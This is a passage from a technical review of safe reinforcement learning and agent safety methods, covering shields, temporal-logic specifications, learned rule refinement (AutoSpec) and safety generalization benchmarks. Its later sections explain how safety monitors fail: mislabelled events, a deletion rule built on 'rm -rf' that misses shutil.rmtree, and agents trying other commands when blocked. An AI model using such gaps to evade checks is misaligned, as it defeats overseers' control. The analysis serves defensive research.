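The shield's guarantee holds without exception as long as its model is accurate. If the map wrongly lists the upper ramp as ordinary floor, the algorithm assumes that a wet robot can stop there. It therefore keeps that state as safe, and the shield lets the robot onto the ramp.

Treating the environment as an opponent can also be too strict. A drone may be unable to rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically, so no flight would count as safe. Probabilistic shields permit an action if, after taking it, the agent can still keep the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that wind could push off course, with a horizon of 20 steps. A threshold of zero forced the drone to fly all the way around a building. Thresholds of 0.03 and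 0.05 let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

However, such a threshold does not limit the total risk. Suppose that on each of four steps an agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the threshold is 10%. The shield allows the risky action on the first step because the agent could choose harmless actions afterwards, and it allows the risky action on each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action every time has a $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ chance of disaster. Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because the alternatives are harder to compute or forbid too much.

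### When the model is learned or wrong

Often nobody has a model of the new environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to learn one while the agent explores. The safety rule is given, and the first shield allows everything. After every 1,000 episodes, a version of the state-merging algorithm ALERGIA turns all the recorded runs into a model with transition probabilities, and a program computes a new shield from it. The model records only what matters for safety, which is the type of terrain and whether a pit is next to the agent.

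Blocking untried actions is safer but limits what the agent can learn. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that actions with unknown effects are harmless, because otherwise the shield would stop the agent from exploring. For the final shield, they propose assuming that such actions break the rule.

They tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds, made up of three layouts in eight sizes each. In two of the layouts, the shield made hardly any difference on the three smallest maps but reduced violations on the larger ones. On the largest map of one layout, all 30 shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still failed to do so after 30,000. In the third layout, where the pits were further from the best paths, the shield had almost no effect at any size. The agent has to fall into some pits before it can learn about them, so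 this method reduces harm on a new map but doesn't prevent it entirely. The shields also looked only two steps ahead, which would be too few for the wet robot's ramp, where stepping off the landing leads to the charger on the third step.

A model can also become inaccurate after deployment. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses specifications that separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees the system must provide. In its first example, a pump drains a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, every action breaks one of the two rules.

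An agent with a fixed shield for both rules obeyed them in every training episode, but its success rate was zero in the test episodes, where the assumption failed. The success rates of two standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning fell from 100% to 1%. The adaptive shield detects the broken assumption, weakens it to fit what has happened, and weakens the guarantees too if they are no longer achievable. In the mine, it changed the pumping rule so that it applied only when there was no methane, and the agent's success rate stayed at 100%.

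"Success" here means obeying the repaired rules, which let the water stay high while there is methane. Relaxing the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction. Logic can't determine which rule to relax, so a person has to set the priority, preferably in advance. In their second example, the video game Seaquest, Georgescu and colleagues made a submarine's oxygen run out faster than the shield assumed. The repair kept the rule that the oxygen must never run out and let the submarine skip some of the divers it was supposed to reach. Relaxing the task is the more natural choice when it conflicts with a safety rule.

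### Matching old skills to a new formula

An agent that has no model of its environment may still have useful skills. *LTL-Transfer*, by Liu, Shah and colleagues, presents an algorithm that carries out a new task by running skills from old tasks in sequence, excluding any that could break the new task's rules. Each task is a formula in linear temporal logic, and an automaton tracks its progress.

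During training, the agent learns a policy, or skill, for each automaton state in each training task. The algorithm then describes each skill by a condition $e_1$ that holds while the skill runs and a condition $e_2$ that holds when it ends. It also runs the skill from every tile to estimate how likely the skill is to end as intended.

For a new task, let $t_1$ be the condition for staying in the current automaton state, $t_2$ the condition for making progress, and $t_\bot$ the condition for irreparable failure. The stricter of two matching tests requires $e_1$ to imply $t_1$ and $e_2$ to imply $t_2$. The relaxed test requires $e_1$ to be compatible with $t_1$ and $e_2$ with $t_2$. It also requires that neither $e_1$ nor $e_2$ be compatible with $t_\bot$, and that $e_2$ not be compatible with $t_1$.

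Suppose the wet robot has to get to a dryer. Then $t_2$ is "dryer" and $t_\bot$ is "recharge". If only one event can occur at a time, the relaxed test gives these results:

| Skill learned from | While it runs ($e_1$) | When it ends ($e_2$) | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reach a dryer" | no dryer | dryer | no, it could recharge on the way |
| "reach a dryer before recharging" | no dryer, no recharge | dryer | yes |

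The algorithm rejects the first skill even if its route to the dryer happens to avoid the charger, because the skill's training did not prevent recharging. If no chain of matching skills completes the task, the algorithm does not start it. Otherwise it runs the most promising skill for the current step and tries the next one if that makes no progress.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four maps of 19 by 19 tiles, inspired by Minecraft, where the agent had to visit objects such as wood, an axe or a bridge. After 50 training tasks, it completed over 90% of 100 unseen tasks with strict ordering rules (such as "no wood before the axe") and all 300 easier ones. It never broke a rule, whereas LTL2Action, a neural network trained on the same tasks, broke rules about as often as an agent acting at random.

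The evidence on safety comes from the tasks with strict ordering rules and from another 100 that mixed strict and loose rules. The 300 easier tasks did not test safety because they contained no rule that the agent could irreparably break. When the algorithm failed under the relaxed test, it was mainly because it had run out of safe skills. Matching cannot prevent accidents, since a robot that slips can land on a forbidden tile even when its skill was trained to avoid that tile. In maps where the agent slipped up to 40% of the time, its success rate fell by only about 3%.

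The skills are tied to one map, because the new tasks take place in the same environment as the old ones. After learning 20 tasks, a four-legged robot completed all 50 new ones the researchers ran on it, but in the same room, divided into 31 cells. The algorithm also accepts only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, so a designer would have to rephrase "never recharge while wet" as "do not recharge while wet until the task is finished".

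### Policies that read the specification

A policy can work on new maps as well as new formulas if the formula is one of its inputs and the maps vary during training. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains such a policy on random lists of subgoals. Each subgoal has a set of events to bring about and a set to avoid, so a list might be "reach green without touching blue, then reach yellow". The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the list and −1 for causing any event that the current subgoal says to avoid.

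For a new formula, a program builds a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite sequences and accepts those that visit an accepting state infinitely often. The program then finds the paths that lead to success and turns each into a list of subgoals. The agent picks the list that looks most promising from where it is, so it can choose a safer destination when the formula allows more than one. On 16 complex formulas, it succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs. In two of the three simulated worlds, the coloured regions or letters were in new random places each time.

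*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy only the current subgoal and treats the avoid list as a hard constraint. Its method, GenZ-LTL, trains a second network to estimate the worst future violation. In effect, this network learns a backward reachable tube for each avoid list. The policy gets one set of distance readings for the place it has to reach and another for the nearest forbidden region, whatever its colour, so what it learns about avoiding blue also applies to green. This requires the same kind of sensor for every colour.

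The researchers compared GenZ-LTL with four other methods in a simulated world where a robot drives between coloured regions. One group of formulas required lists of subgoals like those in DeepLTL's training, and another required longer ones. The table shows the average share of runs that succeeded, followed by the share that broke a rule:

| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
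| LTL2Action | 57% / 17% | 12% / 17% |
| GCRL-LTL | 88% / 5% | 70% / 9% |
| RAD-embeddings | 94% / 4% | 70% / 0% |
| DeepLTL | 91% / 4% | 87% / 3% |
| GenZ-LTL | 99% / 1% | 98% / 1% |

Unfamiliar formulas reduced success more consistently than safety. RAD-embeddings, which gives the policy a numerical summary of the whole automaton, often failed to finish the longer tasks but hardly ever broke a rule in them. The averages don't show how much the methods differed on individual formulas. On one of the longer formulas, DeepLTL broke a rule in 12% of runs and LTL2Action in 49%.

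The most relevant test for a permanent safety rule combined endless tasks with an instruction to always avoid one colour, in runs ten times as long as in training. On three of these tasks, DeepLTL broke the rule in 39%, 38% and 13% of runs, and GenZ-LTL in 7%, 3% and 3%. The longer runs could explain much of the increase. A policy with a 4% chance of a violation in an ordinary episode would break the rule in $1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$ of runs ten times as long, even if it behaved no worse. Even a 3% violation rate would be high for a rule about physical harm, and these policies have no shield to block a bad action at the last moment.

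Handling one subgoal at a time can lead the robot into a violation it can no longer prevent. In the wet robot example, suppose the puddle were on the upper ramp. A dry robot is allowed to step in water, so water is not on its avoid list as it heads for the charger. Once the robot steps in the puddle, the charger is forbidden, but the robot is already sliding towards it. Solving the safety game would reveal this danger because the game's states include the robot's wetness. GenZ-LTL's estimate does not account for it because it covers only the current avoid list. Jackermeier and Abate train on whole lists of subgoals to avoid this kind of short-sightedness, but their method then depends on lists like those in training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy approach can miss a solution that exists.

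These policies also can't show that a task conflicts with a rule. In the building without a dryer, GenZ-LTL would look for one until it reached a time limit, try any alternative subgoals, and then report failure. Guo and colleagues note that such a failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the formulas. A learned automaton could replace the formulas, since each method turns its formula into an automaton or something similar, but none of these experiments tested this.

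### Rules that carry over while the policy still trains

Other methods keep an automaton across tasks but still train the policy. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) starts an agent in a Minecraft-like grid world with simple rules such as "never touch lava". Later rules are more permissive. For example, the agent may cross lava once it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Each rule is a hand-written finite automaton, or "safeguard", that penalises violations. When the agent reaches a new automaton state, it starts with values learned in earlier states, so it is cautious from the beginning.

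Agents trained this way broke the rules less often than agents that had only the final safeguard from the start. Omi and colleagues call the second group the "zero-shot" case, but those agents also trained on the new task. The experiment is evidence that hand-written constraints can be reused, but not that they can be reused without training on the new task.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also trains a new policy for each formula. Its algorithm finds the automaton states from which success is impossible and turns the events that lead there into constraints. Manganaris et al. argue that zero-shot methods are impractical for most real tasks because they need a separate skill for each automaton transition or a separate policy for each safety constraint. GenZ-LTL partly answers this objection by merging sensor readings so that one policy can handle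 any combination of forbidden colours, but this works only in worlds where the sensors allow such merging.

### When the labeller misses an event

All these methods rely on the labeller, and DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and LTL-Transfer assume it is given and correct. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield can keep a drone out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies objects correctly.

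Suppose the wet robot's labeller learned water as blue tiles and misses the clear puddle in the new building. The automaton, the map of the tiles and the shield are all correct. The robot heads for the charger:

| Tile entered | Event reported | True state | State the shield tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| puddle | none | wet | dry |
| landing | none | wet | dry |
| upper ramp | none | wet | dry |
| lower ramp | none | wet | dry |
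| charger | recharge | violated | dry |

If the labeller misses the puddle, a wet robot is recorded as dry. The shield doesn't intervene, because a dry robot may use the ramp, and the log shows a successful run with no violation. If the labeller misses the puddle on one crossing in 20, and the robot goes straight to the charger whenever it is recorded as dry, about one trip in 20 ends with the robot recharging while wet. Improving the automaton or the planner would not change that rate.

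Monitoring the assumptions doesn't help either if the monitor uses the same labels. Georgescu and colleagues' method can detect methane and high water occurring together only if the sensors report both. Omi and colleagues allow the labeller to be uncertain and draw each label at random according to its confidence. If the labeller is 90% confident that the robot is standing in water, the robot would still be labelled dry on one visit in ten.

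A more cautious solution is to track every automaton state the robot could be in. After crossing a floor that it cannot judge, the robot would treat both "dry" and "wet" as possible and stay off the ramp until it had visited the dryer. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields of this kind for environments that the agent can only partly observe. Such shields block some safe actions. The robot would make some unnecessary trips to the dryer, and in a building without one, it would refuse to recharge after crossing any floor it could not judge, even a dry one. The method also requires the labeller to flag the cases where its label is uncertain. If it labels a clear puddle as dry floor with high confidence, the shield will track only the "dry" state.

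## Robots and language-model agents on unseen tasks, with and without explicit rules

Shields and specification-conditioned policies take the safety rule as a separate input. Most robots and language-model agents instead learn the rule together with the skill, from examples of safe behaviour. Their developers don't have to write an automaton or build an event labeller, but the agent may be safe only on the tasks it was trained on.

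In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that better training can't fully solve this problem, because the correct safe behaviour often changes more abruptly from one task to the next than the correct behaviour without safety requirements does.

### Why safe behaviour is hard to guess from similar tasks

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target 50 m ahead. Over open ground, moving the target one metre to the right changes the drone's best heading by about one degree. But if a wall 40 m wide is centred across the route at the halfway point, the shortest safe route goes round whichever end of the wall is nearer the target. Moving the target one metre, from just left of centre to just right of it, can then change the heading by 77 degrees, although the rule "do not hit the wall" is the same for both targets.

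The Lipschitz constant measures how abrupt such changes can be. If $K(Q)$ is the right controller for task $Q$, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\| \le L\,\|Q_1 - Q_2\|$$

holds for every pair of tasks. If the nearest practised task is a distance $d$ away, the right controller for the new task can differ from the practised one by as much as $Ld$. With a constant ten times as large, the practised tasks have to be ten times as close together to give the same worst-case error. If tasks vary in two dimensions, that takes about 100 times as many of them.

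The theorem of Slutzky and colleagues is about a simpler system than the drone. Its state $x$ evolves as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$, where $u$ is the action and $w$ a disturbance. Each step incurs the penalty $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, and the task $Q$ determines which deviations of the state matter most. The "unsafe" controller minimises the expected penalty. The "safe" one minimises the worst penalty that disturbances of limited total size can cause. Both have the form $u = K(Q)x$, and the theorem compares their Lipschitz constants:

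$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is high if the longest-lasting deviations are also the ones that actions can correct most strongly and with the least effort.

The conditions are restrictive. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, which splits the problem into independent one-dimensional ones. Disturbances must be able to affect at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$, and deviations in that direction must not vanish in a single step. The norm $\|A\|$ must also be below a limit that is always less than 0.42, so without any control, the system must lose more than half of any deviation at every step. A drone does not meet this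 last condition, because once it is a metre off course, it stays a metre off until it corrects itself.

Even under these conditions, the factor in front of $\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$ can be less than one, and then the theorem does not show that safety is harder. For one set of values from the experiments ($\|B\| = 0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, $\alpha = 0.9$), the factor equals $0.243/\|A\|$, which is about 4.9 when $\|A\| = 0.05$ but 0.81 when $\|A\| = 0.3$. The factor grows without limit as $\|A\|$ approaches zero, but the ordinary task then becomes trivial, because deviations disappear by themselves whatever $Q$ is. The simulations are more persuasive because the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently higher for the safe controller in randomly generated systems, including many that broke the theorem's conditions.

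The theorem covers only disturbances, not forbidden regions like the wall. It also assumes the agent has learned the practised tasks perfectly, so more data on those tasks would not remove the difficulty.

A separate safety rule avoids this problem because it stays the same across tasks. The safe route can still change abruptly from one target to the next, but a planner can compute it instead of guessing it from similar tasks. Slutzky and colleagues instead suggest learning descriptions of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between the two.

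### Copying a safe teacher

They also trained neural networks, called students, to imitate teachers that either respected or ignored safety. In one experiment, a simulated drone had two seconds to fly towards a target in a space with 25 forbidden cubes. The students were trained on 30 targets and tested on ten others. The cubes never moved, but each student received only the drone's state and the target as input, so the student had to infer where the cubes were from the teacher's detours. Another teacher had learned to withstand gusts with a force of up to 20% of the drone's weight.

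In the other experiment, LLaMA-3.2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, learned to create and update records in customer-management software. It trained on 24 tasks, such as creating an account with a given name and email address, and was tested on six new ones. The teacher was GPT-5.2, a much larger model, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. The student never received these rules, which required, for example, notifying the user before saving personal data and warning the user before entering a phone number that did not have ten digits.

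| Experiment | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | avoids the cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | withstands gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Drone | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Office software | follows the seven rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Office software | ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The two experiments measure error in different units. For the drone, the error is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's rotor commands, divided by the squared size of the teacher's command and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.69 means the commands are off by about 12%, and an error of 24.81 means they are off by about 5%. For the office software, the error is the percentage of actions that do not exactly match the teacher's.

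In both experiments, students of safe teachers lost more accuracy on new tasks. But imitation error does not directly measure unsafe behaviour. The drone students never flew the new routes. The test compared their commands with the teacher's at states taken from the teacher's flights. A small error beside a cube could cause a collision, while a larger one in open space might be harmless, so the table does not show how many students would have hit something.

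Exact matching is an even rougher measure for the office agent. The safe teacher's demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349, because following the safety rules takes extra actions. These make up 12% of the safe teacher's total. If the safe teacher's student failed to match about nine in ten of them and did as well as the other student on the rest, that would account for the whole gap on unseen tasks. The student might have left the warnings out or just worded them differently, and only leaving them out would be a safety failure. The software can check compliance with all seven rules automatically, so counting violations would have shown which happened.

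The experiments also tested only imitation. An agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions, or a student with far more than one billion parameters, might generalise differently. The teacher, GPT-5.2, came closer to zero-shot reuse than the student did, because it received the rules as text and applied them to each office task without further training. However, people wrote them, and the experiment measured how well the student copied the teacher, not how reliably the teacher followed the rules.

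### Counting violations in household manipulation

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures violations directly. Its benchmark has 200 tasks for a simulated robot arm, in six families such as retrieving an object from a cluttered table or putting something in a cabinet. The researchers wrote the safety rules in temporal logic and compiled them into automata that monitor each run without intervening. One rule requires the robot to close a jar before lifting it, so a robot that never touches the jar complies. This rule resembles the wet-robot rule, with an open jar in place of a wet robot and lifting in place of recharging.

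The researchers tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. They fine-tuned four of these models on 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each task, after discarding any that failed the task or broke a rule. Even so, each fine-tuned model broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs, which measuring task success alone would not have revealed.

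Before fine-tuning, the models looked safer than they were, because they often did nothing. Three of them had no violation in 78% to 83% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of tasks. Peng and colleagues therefore record whether the arm ever touches a relevant object, which they call engagement, and split the violation rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

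Fine-tuning π0.5 on safe demonstrations raised engagement from 41% to 84% and reduced the violation rate among engaged runs from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell from 22.3% to 17.5%. The violation rate among engaged runs also fell for π0 and SmolVLA, but they acted so much more often that their overall rates rose, from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. By the overall rate alone, fine-tuning made these two models less safe, and people sharing a kitchen with the robot might agree because they would see more accidents.

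Safe completion, the share of runs that achieve the task without a violation, rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. It stayed below 2% for every model in the cabinet family and in the family where the robot has to clean a container before adding food. Increasing the demonstrations per task from 8 to 40 did not reliably improve safe completion in the cabinet family. All of these demonstrations were safe and successful, so they may contain little about what leads to a violation or how to recover from a near miss. Peng and colleagues suggest collecting runs that cover such moments.

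These results are weak evidence about unseen tasks, because every model was tested on the same tasks it had seen in demonstrations, and each had a separate fine-tuned version for every family. In further tests, the researchers changed the colour of the target object, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects or the room, but kept the goal and the rule the same. The models had different weaknesses. Rewording the instruction removed almost all of SmolVLA's safe completions, while π0.5 suffered most from changes of room or colour. If behaviour depends this much on details irrelevant to the rule, the models have probably not learned the rule in a form that would carry over to a new task.

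### Stating the rule in the instruction

The rule can also be stated explicitly without a program to enforce it. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of three models with the safety rule left out of the instruction, written in English, or written as a logical formula. Each version got the same form of instruction in the test. The table shows the percentage of engaged runs without a violation in two task families:

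| Task family | Model | No rule | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a jar before lifting it | π0.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Close a jar before lifting it | GR00T N1.6 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Close a jar before lifting it | SmolVLA | 30.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Handle a stack without dropping anything | π0.5 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Handle a stack without dropping anything | GR00T N1.6 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 40.5 |
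| Handle a stack without dropping anything | SmolVLA | 22.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |

Stating the rule helped all three models with the jar but had no consistent effect with the stack, possibly because the jar rule tells the robot what to do and when, whereas a robot that drops a box usually lacks the skill to hold it. The experiment cannot confirm this because the families also differ in other ways, including the length of the tasks. Writing the rule in the instruction does not guarantee compliance, since even the best combination violated the rule in more than a quarter of engaged runs.

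Simulated violation rates also predicted physical ones poorly. The researchers ran three models on a physical arm in 12 settings that approximately matched the simulation, with 30 runs in each. Simulated and physical rates of safe completion were strongly correlated ($r = 0.88$), but violation rates were not ($r = 0.09$). A human operator judged the physical runs, whereas the simulated runs were scored with the automata.

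### Refining explicit rules from labelled traces

People wrote all the rules in these experiments. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labels to learn corrections to explicit rules. It starts with expert-written rules for a language-model agent, such as "block any network call", and a fixed library of 16 to 24 predicates for each type of agent. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a single event, such as whether a command contacts an external host. The rules classify a trace, here the record of one session, as unsafe if any rule matches any event in it.

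The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the labelled traces and collects the false alarms and the missed unsafe traces.
2. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest combination of predicates that is true of every missed unsafe trace and of no false alarm.
3. It uses these predicates to edit the rules, by adding a condition, an exception or an alternative, or by dropping a condition.
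4. It scores the edited rules on the labelled traces and keeps the best version if it is an improvement.

In an example from Ma and colleagues, the initial rule flags every network call. It raises nine false alarms on scripts that use a package manager, a program for installing software, so the algorithm adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a trace the rule missed, in which a script reads a password file and contacts an external host in a way the network-call predicate does not detect. The algorithm adds an alternative condition that flags any event with both features.

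The exception makes sense for the old traces but could be dangerous on a new task. If an agent has to install software from an untrusted source, the network-call rule no longer flags the installation, because the labelled traces contained no reason to keep that case forbidden. A robot may have the same problem if its old map contained no puddle on the way to the charger.

Two measures describe how well the rules work. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are really unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag. Ma and colleagues tested agents that run Python code and agents that control a simulated household robot:

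| Agent | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | expert | 0.544 | 0.974 |
| Code | refined | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Household robot | expert | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Household robot | refined | 0.925 | 0.942 |

The experts' rules flagged too much for code and too little for the robot, and refinement corrected both errors. When the researchers replaced inductive logic programming with a simpler way of ranking predicates, recall fell to 0.316 for code and 0.500 for the robot.

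The paper describes these as results on traces held back from learning, but the robot numbers don't fit that description. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe traces with a recall of 0.327, which implies that the test included 52 unsafe traces, as many as the whole data set contains. A separate experiment, in which rules were learned from 70% of the traces and tested on the rest, is therefore better evidence. The refined rules had a recall of 0.917 for code and 0.889 for the robot, so they missed about one unsafe trace in 12 for code and one in nine for the robot.

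In the experiments, people whom the paper does not identify labelled 291 traces by hand. In actual use, the labels are meant to come from users who approve or reject an agent's actions in everyday work. The 91 unsafe code traces came from an existing benchmark, and another language model generated the 100 safe ones with prompts designed to avoid triggering security predicates. This probably made the two groups easier to separate with predicates than traces from real work would be.

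Ten practitioners also rated the refined rules 4.97 out of 5 for how easy they were to understand, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations of its own verdicts. The practitioners saw the correct label for each trace, so their ratings do not show that they could have spotted a faulty rule.

### A new agent is different from a new task

Ma and colleagues ask whether the refined rules generalise across agent configurations, but the 70/30 split does not test this because both parts contain traces from the same agents. The split is not a strong test of new tasks either. The unsafe code traces cover 25 kinds of risk, with up to four traces of each. If a kind has four traces and one is in the test part, the chance that at least one of the others is in the learning part is $1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\%$. Holding back whole kinds of risk would have been a better test.

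A new task changes an agent's goal, while a new agent may pursue the same goal differently. Suppose a rule forbids deleting a user's files, and its predicate recognises the command `rm -rf`. If the same agent gets a new task, such as freeing up disk space instead of fixing a program, it may delete files more often, but it will probably still use that command. A different agent might fix the same program but delete files with the Python function `shutil.rmtree`, which the predicate does not recognise. People would want the same rule for both agents, but the event labeller would miss the new agent's deletions.

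Rules may be applied to a new task or to a new agent doing the same task. They can be robust to one of these changes and not the other, so tests have to vary the task and the agent separately. An update to a deployed agent may change both at once, because a better model is given harder tasks and also finds new ways to do them.

### Reusing safe skills learned from a crowd

Safety can also be stored in skills instead of rules. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) starts from comparisons made by many users who want different things but agree about safety. For example, three users might each want a robot to go to a different place, but all want it to avoid the same danger zone. The aim is to send the robot to a fourth place without collecting new comparisons.

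The obvious method is to fit one reward to all the comparisons, as in other preference models, and add it to the reward for the new task. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one if every user dislikes danger enough. But the fitted reward also reflects the users' goals. If one user supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, it ranks all runs exactly as that user would. A robot that should go to the fourth place is then partly rewarded for going to that user's favourite place. The share the theorem requires is always at least one half and can be close to 100%.

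Lin and Brown's method learns a set of skills. A neural network infers from each user's comparisons a short list of numbers that describes what the user wants, and a low-level policy learns to act accordingly. The method then freezes the low-level policy. For a new task, a high-level policy learns only which skill to use at each moment, and its reward contains no safety term.

They tested this in six simulated environments, including robots that had to avoid certain areas or stay below a speed limit. The new tasks included goals that had played no part in the comparisons. In the table, a reward of 1 is what a method with access to the true safety rule earned, and a cost of 1 is the number of violations when training ignores safety:

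| Method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New reward and crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| New reward plus a reward learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Frozen skills, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

The frozen skills removed 97% to 98% of the violations. A reward learned from comparisons about safety alone did slightly better on both measures. If people can judge safety separately from their other preferences, learning a separate safety rule is the simpler option. The skills are more useful when the available comparisons mix safety with other preferences.

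All the comparisons came from programs with known rewards. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the answers at random, safety worsened but task performance hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only performance would not notice the decline. The high-level policy learned from stored runs, without new trial and error. Those runs came from agents the researchers had trained for each goal both with and without the true safety reward, which probably made the new tasks more familiar than they would be in practice.

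Lin and Brown prove that any combination of the skills is safe if each skill is optimal for its own learned reward. But they define danger as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, so the guarantee can fail for rules that depend on history. Suppose the robot must not recharge while wet. One skill takes it through water, then to a dryer and then to the charger, and another takes it straight to the charger along a dry route. Each skill is safe when used from start to finish, but if the high-level policy switches from the first to the second just after the water, the robot recharges while wet. Adding the robot's wetness to its state would fix this, as it did for cost functions, but someone has to know that wetness matters.

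### Which results bear on zero-shot reuse

| Work | Where the safety knowledge is | What was new in the test | Training for the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slutzky and colleagues | in the policy | the drone's target or the office task | none |
| Peng and colleagues | in the policy, sometimes also in the instruction | appearance, wording, positions or room | none |
| Ma and colleagues | in explicit rules | more traces from the same agents | none |
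| Lin and Brown | in frozen skills | the goal | a new high-level policy |

The frozen skills are evidence only for reusing constraints, in a broad sense of "constraint", because the robot still needs training for each new goal. The office and drone students faced new tasks without training on them, but they had no separate rule to reuse. Their errors are evidence about the alternative to zero-shot reuse, hoping that safe habits carry over. The manipulation benchmark tests those habits under changed conditions rather than on new tasks.

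Only the refined rules for code and household agents were both learned from labels and applied unchanged to new cases, but they classified finished traces rather than controlling an agent. Blocking actions during a run would have changed what the agents did next. An agent that cannot run `rm -rf` may try another command to free up space, and the recorded traces contain no such second attempts. Recall on these traces could therefore overstate how much harm the rules would prevent during a run.
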